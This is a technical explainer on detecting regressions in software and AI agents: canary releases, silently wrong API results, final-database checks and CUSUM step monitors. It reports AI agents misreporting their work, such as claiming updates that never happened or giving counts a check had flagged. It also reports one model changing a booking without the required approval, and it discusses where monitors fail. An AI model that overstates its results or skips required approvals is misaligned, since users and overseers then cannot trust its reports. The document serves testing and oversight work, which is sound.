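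3. Record the same measures for both groups, such as failed requests and response times.
4. Compare each measure with a statistical test, and combine the results into a score from 0 to 100.
5. If the score is high, continue the release. If it is low, go back to the old version. In between, ask a person.

Spinnaker's documentation suggests 95 and 75 as starting values for the two thresholds. Google recommends repeating the comparison with a larger share of traffic before releasing to everyone.

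Step 2 uses a fresh baseline instead of the servers already running the old version because servers that have run for weeks have had time to store frequently used data in memory. They may respond faster than a newly started canary even if the two versions are equally good. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary* therefore recommends starting both groups at the same time and at the same size.

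Recording the groups separately matters just as much. In Google's example, a new version receives 5% of the traffic and fails on 20% of its requests. The overall error rate rises by only 1 percentage point, which an operator might mistake for normal variation. Separate measurements show the canary's 20% error rate alongside a rate close to zero for the old version.

Google advises choosing at most about a dozen measures, starting with those whose changes users would notice. A measure such as processor use can rise without harming anyone, and if it keeps setting off alarms, operators start to ignore the canary or switch it off.

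### How many requests it takes

Suppose the old version fails on a share *p*₁ of requests and the new one on a share *p*₂. A common standard is a test with 5% significance and 80% power. It has a false alarm rate of 5% when the versions are equally good, and a detection rate of 80% when the difference is as large as assumed. Each group then needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

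requests. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

Detecting a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2% takes 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.0001, or about 2,300 requests per group. Detecting a rise from 1% to 1.1% takes 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0109) / 0.000001, or about 163,000. The second rise is a tenth as large but takes about 70 times as many requests to detect.

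The waiting time depends on the traffic. For a service with a million requests a day that sends 1% of them to the canary, it looks like this:

| Errors rise from 1% to | Requests per group | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | About 40 | 6 minutes |
| 5% | 280 | 40 minutes |
| 2% | 2,300 | 5.6 hours |
| 1.1% | 163,000 | 16 days |

In the third case, the canary causes about 23 extra failures before the test has enough data. A full release would cause about 2,300 in the same time.

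A team that releases every day can't wait 16 days. With a one-day canary, it has only about a 10% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 1.1%, and ten such releases in a row would double the error rate. A canary only shows whether the new version is worse than the previous one, so Google also recommends fixed limits for the whole service.

### Common ways to get a wrong verdict

The calculation assumes a single test at the end, but engineers want to stop a bad release early, so they check the results as they come in. If they run the 5% test at ten evenly spaced points and stop at the first significant result, they will stop about 19% of healthy releases. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) describes a method that Netflix uses to avoid this. The method keeps the false alarm rate at the chosen level however often the test runs, so a program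 can monitor the release continuously and stop it automatically. Similar methods can monitor the steps of a single agent run.

Using many measures also raises the chance of a false alarm. With twelve independent measures, each tested at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%.

Kayenta's standard method is stricter. According to Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works*, it uses the Mann–Whitney U test, which compares the ranks of the values in the two groups and doesn't assume that the values follow a bell curve. It flags a measure only if the 98% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely outside a band of small differences around zero. This prevents many false alarms but misses some real problems. In one of Spinnaker's examples, the canary's responses are 23% slower, above the operator's 20% limit, but the canary passes because the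 data is too noisy.

The combined score can hide a failure too. If one of the 20 measures in a group fails, the group scores 95, which is just enough to pass. Operators can mark a measure as critical, so a serious failure on it sets the whole score to zero.

Kayenta can be set to replace missing values with zeros. This makes sense for error counts, because a service without errors may record nothing. But if error recording is broken, both groups show only zeros, and the measure passes without comparing any real data. For measures that should always have data, the operator can instead make missing data count as a failure.

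### How well canaries work at Google

*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes Google's internal system, which evaluates hundreds of thousands of changes a day. The system needs at least five minutes of data and returns only "pass" or "fail". Davidovič and Beyer estimate that it has probably prevented hundreds of outages serious enough to require a formal review, and they report noticeably more such reviews in groups that don't use it. According to Google Cloud, the navigation app Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents.

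These are the companies' own estimates, and groups that use canaries may also be more careful in other ways. Davidovič and Beyer considered ignoring a random share of the alarms to measure what would happen, but rejected the idea because the damage from outages varies too much to give a clear answer. Instead, they looked at major outages that the system could have prevented but didn't, and added the features it lacked.

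Some failures happened because users ignored a correct alarm and released a broken version. The system also adjusts to past results, so if someone keeps retrying a dangerous release, it eventually treats the bad behavior as normal and stops flagging it. DART has a similar weakness when a developer accepts a bug as the new expected result.

### A fault that crashed computers at once

The security company CrowdStrike released an update at 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024 that crashed Windows computers running its Falcon software. CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but many computers had already received it. Ten days later, about 99% of Falcon installations on Windows were online again.

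The update was a file of rules for recognizing attacks. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the rules, which could refer to 21 input values, and the program, which supplied only 20. In the tests and in earlier files, the rule for the 21st value was a wildcard that matched anything, so the program never read the missing value. One of the new rules required the program to compare the 21st value, so it read past the end of the list and crashed Windows. An automatic validator had approved the file because it was also designed for 21 values.

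CrowdStrike already released new versions of the Falcon program in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that rule files, which count as configuration data, didn't go through these stages. The company relied on the validator, a stress test from March, and the success of four earlier files of the same kind.

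Nearly every machine that received the update crashed, so a canary release to a few dozen machines would have revealed the fault within minutes, and the rollout would have stopped before it harmed most customers. Loading the file on a single test computer would probably have revealed the fault even sooner.

A canary release that compared reported errors might still have missed the fault, because a crashed computer may be unable to report an error. Counting the machines that are still connected avoids this problem. CrowdStrike has that figure, which normally varies by about 1% from week to week. The company now releases rule files in stages and collects data at each stage before moving to the next.

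### Worse answers without any errors

The crashes at least made the CrowdStrike fault obvious. Between August and early September 2025, three bugs made the answers of Anthropic's model Claude worse while the service kept running. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes them:

- From August 5, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made this worse on August 29, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message.
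- From August 25, a configuration error occasionally made very unlikely tokens likely. Some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.
- A code change in the same days exposed a bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. When Claude chose its next token, the bug sometimes removed the most likely one from the list. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next.

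Anthropic already released changes to small canary groups first, but its benchmarks and performance measures didn't show what users were noticing, partly because Claude often recovers well from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, and the overlapping bugs produced reports that seemed to contradict each other. Anthropic credits detailed user reports with helping to isolate the bugs in its official incident record, *Model output quality* (2025).

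The sample-size formula shows how hard the routing error would have been to find at first. If 5% of normal answers and 15% of misrouted ones are bad (Anthropic published no such rates), misrouting 0.8% of requests raises the overall share of bad answers from 5% to 5.08%. Detecting this rise takes about 1.2 million graded answers per group. When 16% of requests are misrouted, the share rises to 6.6%, and about 3,300 answers per group are enough. Comparing the wrong servers directly with the right ones takes only about 140 answers per group, however many requests are misrouted. Breaking results down by server would therefore have helped far more than collecting more results.

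Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and plans to run them continuously on the systems that serve users. It also added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. This test takes few resources to run and would probably catch the second bug again, but not the other two.

The most likely token must always be on the list of candidates, and the compiler bug broke this invariant. A script could have tested for this by comparing the fast, approximate selection with an exact one on a sample of requests, if it ran on the affected chips with realistic batch sizes. Software engineer Mike Hearn, quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), criticized the apparent lack of unit tests and noted that Anthropic's planned fixes relied mainly on more evaluations.

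### The same problem in a coding agent

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a similar case, this time in an agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The last column below is a judgment about what a canary limited to speed, cost and errors would probably have found:

| Change | In effect (2026) | What users noticed | Likely canary result |
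|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | March 4 – April 7 | Claude seemed less intelligent | Faster, so better |
| Deleting old reasoning from idle sessions | March 26 – April 10 | Forgetfulness and repetition | Higher cost in some sessions |
| An instruction to write less | April 16 – 20 | Worse code | Shorter answers, as intended |

A canary could have scored the first and third changes as improvements, because each was meant to lower a number and did.

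The second change contained a bug. When someone returned to a session after more than an hour, the program was supposed to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once, but it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to notice. A canary made up only of newly started sessions would not have revealed the bug for the first hour, because none of them could have been idle long enough to trigger it.

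A longer one might have caught it. The repeated deletions stopped the system from reusing stored input, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. How often sessions reuse stored input is easy to record. Comparing that rate in resumed sessions only, with and without the change, would probably have revealed the bug without anyone having to judge Claude's answers.

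The instruction to write less passed several weeks of internal tests, but a broader set of evaluations later included one that showed a 3% drop. If the drop was from 70% to 67% of tasks solved, a test with separate tasks for each version would need about 3,800 tasks per group to detect it reliably.

By then, according to Fortune (2026), several heavy users had said they had canceled their subscriptions, and a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic promised broader evaluations, gradual rollouts and a waiting period for changes that might make Claude less capable. A gradual rollout limits how many people a bad change affects, but stopping it in time still requires a measure that reflects declines in the quality of the work.

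### Canaries for agents

For agents too, it makes sense to compare the old and new versions side by side and to give the new version little work at first. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a recommendation to put a new agent through replays of old tasks, an isolated test environment, a canary and an independent review before wider release. The comparison has much less statistical power for agents than for web requests, because most operators have far fewer runs.

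Suppose a team's agents complete 100 runs a day, and a new version doubles the rate of silent failures from 5% to 10%. Detecting the increase takes about 430 runs per group. If the canary gets a tenth of the runs, collecting 430 takes 43 days. If it gets half, collecting them takes 9 days, but half of the work is exposed to the bad version.

Even that number assumes that someone judges every run correctly. Suppose a check instead catches 60% of silent failures and wrongly flags 5% of healthy runs. When silent failures rise from 5% to 10% of runs, the share of flagged runs rises only from 7.75% to 10.5%. Each group then needs about 1,700 runs, four times as many as with perfect judgments.

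Some measures that are easy to compute work much better. If a new version raises the share of no-op runs from 2% to 10%, counting the runs that changed no files reveals the increase after about 135 runs per group. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests also measuring how often the agent uses each of its tools, and recommends going back to the old version if the pattern becomes abnormal. If a coding agent suddenly runs fewer tests, for instance, it may have stopped checking its work. The new version may also need fewer attempts, so somebody should read a few runs before deciding.

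Agents' tasks also vary more than web requests, so in a small sample one group may get harder tasks. Running both versions on the same saved tasks removes this difference. If 6% of tasks succeed only with the old version and 1% only with the new one, about 220 tasks are enough to detect the five-point drop. That takes 440 runs, compared with 860 for separate groups.

*RADE* (2026) proposes a simple statistic for such replays, the share of requests on which the two versions choose a different type of outcome:

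*D* = Pr[*g*_old(*x*) ≠ *g*_new(*x*)]

*g*(*x*) is the type of outcome for request *x*, such as answering, refusing, passing it to a human or authorizing an action. If 18 of 300 saved requests have a different type of outcome, *D* is 6%, and a person can review those 18. Some of the changes may be improvements. The statistic misses a wrong answer that replaces a right one, because both count as answering. Because agents make random choices, an operator should first run the old version twice to see how often its outcomes differ between runs.

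Replays and canaries are riskier when an agent can act. Google warns that artificial test traffic sent to a billing system might charge real customers. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) considers an ordinary split of traffic enough for an agent that only reads and summarizes. For an agent that changes records, it suggests requiring approval for each action or using *shadow mode*, in which the new version runs alongside the old one without its actions taking effect. Shadow mode is safer but tests less. If the agent's first action is to create an order and no order appears, its later steps no longer resemble a real run.

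A canary must last at least as long as one run. Google's guide gives this rule for slow jobs such as video encoding, and says that the same group of machines should handle all stages of a job. An agent that works overnight should likewise keep the same version until morning. The two groups should also have separate files and databases where possible. If a canary agent writes a wrong price into a shared table and a control agent uses it, both groups get worse and the difference between them shrinks.

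A canary release also can't detect a change that reaches both groups at once. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) point out that companies sometimes update the models they host without changing the version name. If both groups call such a model, comparing them won't reveal the update. Rerunning a fixed set of tests on a schedule can reveal it, and in their exploratory trial, tests aimed at particular risks found declines that overall scores missed. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), simulated multi-turn conversations exposed invented product features and forgotten context that ordinary software tests had not caught.

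Some agents modify their own instructions or tools as they work. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* recommends treating every modification during a canary as a new version, unless a separately justified method covers such learning. The count of runs then restarts at zero, so an agent that changes itself every night would never complete a 43-day canary.

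## Tool calls that return success with the wrong result

An agent's work can also be wrong because a tool reported success but returned the wrong data. Many of these tools are *APIs*, services through which one program requests data from another. Suppose an agent queries a catalog's API for the number of tumor samples that passed quality control. The agent copies the name of the quality filter from documentation that misspells it, so the catalog ignores the filter and counts all the tumor samples. It returns the success code 200 and a believable number, and the agent bases the rest of its work on that number.

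*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested 15 public research APIs with plausible but wrong filter names. Ten returned a success code (200) and the unfiltered count for at least one wrong name. ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, returned 2,921,148 instead of 4,225. iNaturalist, which records wildlife sightings, returned 18,185 instead of 11,212, an error that is much harder to notice. The other five rejected the wrong names with an error.

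Three APIs ignored a filter when its value contained a typo, such as an impossible date. Six of the 14 that could be tested for page limits returned fewer records than requested without reporting an error. Of the 15 APIs, 11 had at least one fault of this kind. The figures measure how the services respond to a mistaken request, but not how often agents make one.

### Checks that every correct tool passes

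SilentGuard, the system that Dip and colleagues built, adds checks to the *harness*, the code that runs an agent's tool calls. Its *exact checks* are invariants, so a correct tool should always pass them:

- The request uses only parameters that the API's documentation lists.
- Every returned record meets the filter.
- No record appears twice.
- The number of records matches the total that the API states.
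- Changing a filter's value changes the count.
- Counts from related queries add up.

The last check is useful when the API returns only a number, because there are no records to inspect. Every tumor sample either passed quality control or didn't, so

*N*(tumor and passed) + *N*(tumor and not passed) = *N*(tumor).

The harness sends the second and third queries itself. Suppose the catalog holds 120 tumor samples, of which 90 passed. The table shows the counts that different faults would produce (the numbers are invented, but the faults are among those that Dip and colleagues tested):

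| What the catalog does | Tumor, passed | Tumor, not passed | Tumor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works correctly | 90 | 30 | 120 | Pass |
| Ignores the quality filter | 120 | 120 | 120 | Alarm |
| Never reports more than 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Alarm |
| Adds 1 to every count | 91 | 31 | 121 | Alarm |
| Ignores the word "not" | 90 | 90 | 120 | Alarm, though 90 is right |
| Counts "pass-provisional" as "pass" | 100 | 20 | 120 | Pass, though 100 is wrong |

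The harness repeats the test for each condition in the request, which takes two extra queries per condition. Testing only the last condition would miss an earlier one that the tool ignored.

The check is exact only under some assumptions. If five tumor samples have no quality result, a correct catalog may return 90 and 25, which don't add up to 120, and the check raises a false alarm. Records added between the queries can also cause a false alarm. Changing a filter's value is a somewhat weaker test, since two values can have the same count by chance. This test caught 26 of the 28 wrong filter names that the real APIs ignored.

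### Learned checks and the rule for acting on them

For the many tools that have no such invariant, SilentGuard learns checks from responses known to be good. If every past response contained a positive price and an arrival date after the departure date, the harness checks that new ones do too. These *learned checks* can raise false alarms, because a correct response may differ from the earlier ones.

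SilentGuard estimates the false alarm rate of a learned check as 1/(*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of good responses on which it held. After 8 good responses the estimate is 10%, and after 98 it is 1%. For exact checks it is zero. The harness then follows this rule:

1. If the result passes every check, release it to the agent.
2. If it fails a check, send the same request once more, and release the new result if that passes.
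3. If it fails again, and the estimated false alarm rate of a failed check is at most 1%, withhold the value.
4. Otherwise, leave the value visible and add a warning.

When the task is to report a count, the harness also rejects any answer that didn't come from a query that passed. After two rejections, the harness reports that the count cannot be determined.

Each learned check in the experiments had held on at most 52 good responses, and 52 corresponds to an estimated false alarm rate of 1.85%. So in practice, SilentGuard withheld values only after an exact check failed.

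### Why a warning wasn't enough

Dip and colleagues built a catalog of 400 invented records and wrote 36 questions, each asking how many records met two or three conditions. They could calculate every correct answer from the data. They then put one of six faults into the catalog, such as an ignored filter, and left it there for the whole run, so asking again gave the same wrong number. Seven open-weight models answered every question twice under each fault and twice without a fault:

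| Method | Wrong answers with a fault | Correct answers with a fault | "Cannot be determined" or no count, with a fault | Correct answers without a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% | 84.9% |
| Warning from learned checks | 72.2% | 16.6% | 11.2% | 86.1% |
| Warning from the exact check | 70.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% | 86.3% |
| The same, with permission to give no number | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% | 83.5% |
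| SilentGuard | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% | 84.9% |

The learned checks failed because a wrong count looks just like a right one. They raised an alarm in 3.5% of the runs with a fault and 6.2% of those without one.

The exact check found the faults, but most agents reported the number anyway. When a language model judged each result using the extra queries, it flagged 82.4% of the runs with a fault, but the agent still reported the suspect count in 77.4% of the flagged runs. Explicitly allowing agents to give no number greatly reduced wrong answers on average, but the share of wrong answers still ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model.

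Three more capable models, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, also accepted the wrong counts. Without a check, they gave wrong answers in 59–89% of runs with a fault, and GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate. A warning reduced Sol's rate to 11% but also lowered its accuracy in runs without a fault from 99% to 78%. With SilentGuard, the three models gave wrong answers in at most 1.4% of runs and averaged 98% accuracy in runs without a fault.

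### Detection, false alarms and cost

In a separate test of the harness without a model, the exact check flagged 97.2% of the results from the faulty catalog. For the rest, the ignored filter did not affect the count, so the answer was still right. The check raised no false alarms on the working catalog or on 49 correct queries to real APIs.

These good results apply to faults that the check can detect. Dip and colleagues wrote six more faults after finishing SilentGuard and ran 216 questions through the harness. Without a check, 132 of the counts were wrong. With SilentGuard, 53 were still wrong, because the faulty counts added up. It withheld 122 counts, including 43 that were correct even though the catalog was faulty.

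SilentGuard needs no extra calls to a language model, but a run with a fault took 18.9 seconds instead of 9.2 and used nearly three times as many tokens, partly because the agent kept trying other queries. The harness sent an average of 5.2 extra queries to check each result. Stopping at the first failed condition reduces the average to 2.3 for faulty results without missing any, but it remains 5.2 for healthy results.

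Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how often tools fail and how much harm a wrong number does. Dip and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of runs have a fault, agents without a check answer 90% of questions and get 24.6% of those answers wrong. With SilentGuard, they answer 67% and get 3.3% wrong.

A check that needs no extra queries to the data did just as well as SilentGuard on real APIs. Agents answered questions using nine public APIs, with documentation that gave one wrong filter name. They gave wrong answers in 89.8% of runs without a check, 21.3% with SilentGuard, and 21.0% with a check that only looked for the parameter in the API's published list. This last check also raised correct answers from 3.5% to 70.8%, because the harness told the agent which parameters were allowed and the agent could correct its request.

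The parameter check can't detect a badly formatted value in a valid filter. When the documentation gave the wrong format for iNaturalist's dates, every answer was wrong with the parameter check alone. The full system reduced wrong answers to 20%, but only 2.9% were correct, and in the rest the agent gave no number.

Repeating every call works better than SilentGuard when faults are brief. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of multi-step tasks for which all of SilentGuard's checks were learned, half of the silent faults affected only the first call. Agents completed 43.7% of the tasks with silent faults when the harness sent every call twice, and 36.0% with SilentGuard. But sending every call twice repeated an average of 2.36 bookings, payments or messages per run, compared with 0.24 for SilentGuard. A harness should therefore repeat only calls that read data and actions known to be harmless to repeat.

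### Comparing the tool calls with the final database

SilentGuard doesn't detect an agent that receives correct data and then changes the wrong record. ThinkingBox, the test environment that Li and colleagues built, checks the database after the agent has finished. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a traveler who asks for a quiet hotel room. The agent replies that it has added the request, but the booking hasn't changed. To pass, the run has to produce these records:

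| Record | Before the run | Required after the run |
|---|---|---|
| Booking: special requests | Empty | Quiet room away from elevators and ice machines |
| Support ticket: status | Open | Solved |
| Support ticket: resolution | Not set | Modification completed |

Each run starts with a fresh copy of the same records. At the end, a program compares a hash of the whole database with a hash of the expected one. If the hashes differ, it lists the fields that don't match. The agent can reach the right result by any route, such as looking up the ticket before or after the booking. An operator can compare a coding agent's files in much the same way.

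Li and colleagues ran 18 models on all 507 tasks, 20 times each. Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5% of its runs. It passed 401 tasks at least once but only 241 every time. Kimi-K3 passed more tasks at least once (476) but 68 every time. Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them* adds the newer Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 67.2% of its runs and also passed 241 tasks every time. One successful run is therefore weak evidence that the next will succeed, so an operator who needs reliable results has to check every run.

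To find out how many failures the tool calls alone would reveal, Li and colleagues took 121,680 runs by 12 models. The database check failed 79,853 of them, about two thirds. Many of these looked successful:

| Sign of success | Share of failed runs that showed it |
|---|---|
| The agent ended with a closing message and no question | 84.9% |
| It had also called a tool that changes records | 80.9% |
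| The last tool response also contained no error | 67.2% |

A check that required all three signs would have caught only about a third of the failures. Microsoft doesn't report how many successful runs lacked one of the signs, so the check's false alarm rate is unknown.

The final database differed from the expected one in 98.95% of the failed runs, but this isn't a fair measure of how well the database check detects failures, because that check defined failure in nearly every task. A field had the wrong value in 77.6% of the failed runs, the agent made an extra change in 43.3%, and a required change was missing in 25.4%. Many runs had more than one of these problems.

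The counts also give a rough idea of how well a simple change check would work. About 4% of the failed runs ended with a closing message even though the agent never called a tool that changes records. A change check would catch nearly all of these, as well as runs in which every attempted change failed.

Unlike the faulty catalog, the tools in ThinkingBox usually reported their own errors. In one run, a newly promoted employee asked for permission to edit an internal system. The tool returned an error because the employee already had read-only access, but the agent replied that it had updated the access. On average across models, the main visible problem in 79.9% of failures was an error, an unmet condition or an empty search from which the agent didn't recover. But flagging every run with an error would probably cause many false alarms. GPT-6 Astra averaged 2.1 tool errors per run, and 58%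 of its runs passed.

### What each layer can detect

A status code shows whether the service handled a request, the response shows what it returned, and the database shows what the agent left behind. Each can reveal failures that the others miss:

| Failure | Status code | Response | Final database |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service is down | Detected | No response to check | Detected if a required change is missing |
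| A search ignores a filter and returns records | Missed | Detected | Missed if the agent only reports the result |
| A search ignores a filter and returns a count | Missed | Detected only with extra queries | Missed if the agent only reports the result |
| A tool reports an update but stores nothing | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| The agent changes a booking without the required approval | Missed | Missed | Detected |
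| The agent makes the right change but describes it wrongly | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Checking the database can't replace checking the responses, because an agent that reports a wrong count may leave every record unchanged. Recomputing the agent's total from the tool's results wouldn't help either, since those results are already wrong.

Reading the record back after every update would reveal a tool that stores nothing, as with the form for saving notes. Dip and colleagues list this as an exact check but didn't test it. The harness can take the expected value from the agent's request, so nobody has to write it down. But the check would miss a mistake in the request itself, because it only confirms that the tool did what the agent asked.

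### Someone has to define the right state

In another ThinkingBox task, a traveler wants to exchange a suite for a deluxe room in a $1,450 booking. Company policy requires a manager's approval first. In 15 of 20 runs, Qwen3.8-27B changed the room without approval, refunded money, marked the ticket as solved and told the traveler that the change was done. The database then held consistent records that matched the traveler's request, so finding the error required knowing the policy.

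The policy may require a change that the customer never asks for. In one retail task, a customer asks only for the status of a support ticket about a package that the carrier marked as delivered but that never arrived. The store's rules require such tickets to be put on hold during the investigation, so an agent that reports the status but leaves the ticket open fails the task.

Li and colleagues therefore had to write the expected database for each task before the run, using rules of about 900 to 3,700 words per company. People reviewed each of the 507 tasks. Each task has a single correct final state, so the researchers left out requests that an employee could reasonably resolve in several ways.

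In 477 of the tasks, the check doesn't cover what the agent tells the customer. The final records also may not show how the agent produced them. *Willful Disobedience*, which presents a tool for analyzing records of agents' steps, notes that checking only outcomes can miss unsafe tool use and violations of instructions.

Outside a test, other people and programs change the database while the agent works, so an operator usually can't compare all of it with a prepared copy. Rules that cover a whole type of task are more practical. A rule that no booking of this kind may change without a recorded approval would have caught all 15 hotel failures, without anyone predicting each booking's final state. It would still miss smaller mistakes. After further training, the same model didn't change the booking or payments in any of 20 runs, but one run failed because an expected tag was missing.

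## Monitoring an agent's steps for sudden change

Comparing the final database with the correct one works only after the agent has finished. A monitor that follows the run as it happens could stop a failing agent before it spends more money or changes more records. The monitor needs *telemetry*, which is data recorded at each step, such as which tool the agent called, how long the call took, whether it returned an error and how long the output was.

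In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) tested how many failures such a monitor can catch with less than a millisecond of computing per step. The 2,823 runs used agents built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and three small models that run locally, each with between 3 and 8 billion weights. All four models are well behind the best models of late 2026. Dubey caused most of the failures on purpose, for example by corrupting what a tool returned.

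Dubey, the paper's only author, writes in the introduction that 770 of the runs used real tools, but writes in a later section that all of them did.

### How small deviations add up

The monitor learns only from healthy runs, so it needs no examples of failures. It turns each step into 43 numbers that describe the text, the model's uncertainty about its own words, and the action. A small neural network then predicts the next step's numbers, and a larger prediction error means that step is more unusual.

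An unusual step alone proves little, because healthy agents also do unexpected things. The monitor therefore adds up the deviations with a method called CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for quality control in factories:

*S*_t = max(0, *S*_(t−1) + *z*_t − *k*)

Here *z*_t measures how unusual step *t* is, in standard deviations from the healthy average. The monitor subtracts a small constant *k* at every step so that ordinary variation doesn't build up. The sum can't fall below zero, so a long healthy stretch doesn't hide a later problem. The monitor raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a threshold *h*.

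In this invented example, *k* is 0.5 and *h* is 5:

| Step | Deviation *z* | Calculation | Sum *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 + 0.2 − 0.5, below zero | 0 |
| 2 | −0.6 | 0 − 0.6 − 0.5, below zero | 0 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0 + 1.8 − 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 1.3 + 1.9 − 0.5 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 2.7 + 1.7 − 0.5 | 3.9 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 3.9 + 2.0 − 0.5 | 5.4, alarm |

A rule that checks one step at a time usually requires a deviation of 3, so none of these steps would trigger it. If healthy steps vary independently and follow a bell curve, about one in 22 has a deviation above 1.7. Four in a row would happen by chance about four times in a million.

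A textbook chapter on quality control, *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, compares the two rules. It recommends setting *k* to half the shift that one wants to detect. With the values used above, and counting shifts in either direction, the average number of measurements before an alarm is:

| Shift, in standard deviations | Single-measurement rule | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
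| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

CUSUM finds small, lasting shifts much sooner than the simpler rule, which is slightly faster for large ones. Factories often use both. Ten measurements is a small number on a production line, but an agent's whole run may be shorter than that.

Long runs are more prone to false alarms because every step is another chance for one, as with repeated tests during a canary release. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies CUSUM to the tokens of a single answer, points out that keeping false alarms to 1% of 120-token answers requires a rate of about 0.01% per token. Dubey avoids this problem by recording the highest sum in each of a set of healthy runs and choosing the threshold that only 5% of those sums exceed.

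Dubey also keeps a separate sum for the text, the uncertainty and the action, and compares the highest of the three with the threshold. If the monitor averaged all 43 numbers, a change confined to the four uncertainty numbers would hardly show. Using separate sums mattered more than the choice of neural network. The uncertainty numbers added almost nothing, so operators whose model provider doesn't supply them lose little.

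### Count steps, not seconds

Some monitors let old evidence fade with time instead of subtracting a fixed amount per step. In *Bistable by Construction*, Modgil (2026) replayed 20 runs of a coding agent, keeping the errors the same but changing the pauses between actions. One monitor added 0.15 to its score for every error, halved the score every 150 seconds, and raised an alarm at 0.7. With no pauses, the score crossed the threshold in every run and then stayed above it nearly all the time, but with a minute between actions it never got that high.

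A CUSUM on the same errors gave identical alarms at every speed. It added 1 for an error, subtracted 0.1 at each step, and raised an alarm at 1. The first error brings the sum to 0.9, so a second one triggers the alarm if at most eight error-free steps separate them.

An alarm that repeats at every step is also of little use. In a live run of 32 actions, another of Modgil's scores was above its threshold on 25 of them. A rule that raised an alarm only when the score first crossed the threshold raised just one. This reduces the noise, but the alarm may not come when a person would want to step in. On the one run that people had labeled for this, the rule didn't match their choices.

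### Which failures the monitor caught

Dubey reports detection rates for nine sets of runs by live agents. They vary widely between sets:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Looping | The agent repeats the same actions | 48–100% |
| Tool cascade | Tool errors pile up | 17–100%, and at least 55% in seven of nine sets |
| Goal drift | The agent starts pursuing a different goal | 66–86% in four of the five sets that include it |
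| Malformed data | A tool returns garbled data | 5–50% |
| Wrong document | A search returns an irrelevant text | 0–20% |

The last two rates are low because an agent working from the wrong document reads, searches and writes much as it would with the right one. Dubey therefore added nine measurements of the content, such as whether a result resembles the query and whether its format is valid. These raised detection of content failures from about 28% to 59%. However, no telemetry of this kind can reveal a wrong but believable number, because it looks normal.

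The monitor also catches fewer failures when the run ends soon after the mistake. Dubey tested it on AFTraj-2K, a public collection of agent runs that other researchers introduced in *AgentForesight* (2026), and it caught only 4.8% of the failures. In 61% of the failed runs, at most three steps remained after the mistake, and the monitor caught none of those. When at least nine steps remained, it caught 51%. *AgentForesight* reports a much higher score on its own measure (66.44 out of 100), but it uses a 7-billion-parameter model to examine every step.

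The monitor does best on loops, but most operators already have simpler tools for those. According to *The cognitive companion* (2026), the agent framework LangGraph stops a run after 25 steps by default, and the OpenHands framework has fixed rules for five ways of getting stuck. The simpler monitors in Dubey's comparison don't include a rule of this kind, so it isn't clear how much the trained monitor adds to such rules in detecting loops.

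Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested the same basic idea on 660 customer-service runs. Their monitor also learned only from successful runs. They measured how well each signal ranked failed runs above successful ones (0.5 is chance):

| Signal | Score |
|---|---|
| How far the text is from that of successful runs | 0.55 |
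| Length of the transcript | 0.64 |
| A detector of repeated cycles | 0.67 |
| Number of steps | 0.72 |
| The model's internal activations | 0.79 |

Counting steps takes one line of code, and it beat every signal except the activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally. Only someone running the model can read those. A new monitor should therefore beat the step count before anyone pays for it. The count isn't reliable on every kind of task, though. It scored 0.77 on airline tasks, where failing agents worked longer before giving up, but only 0.59 on retail tasks.

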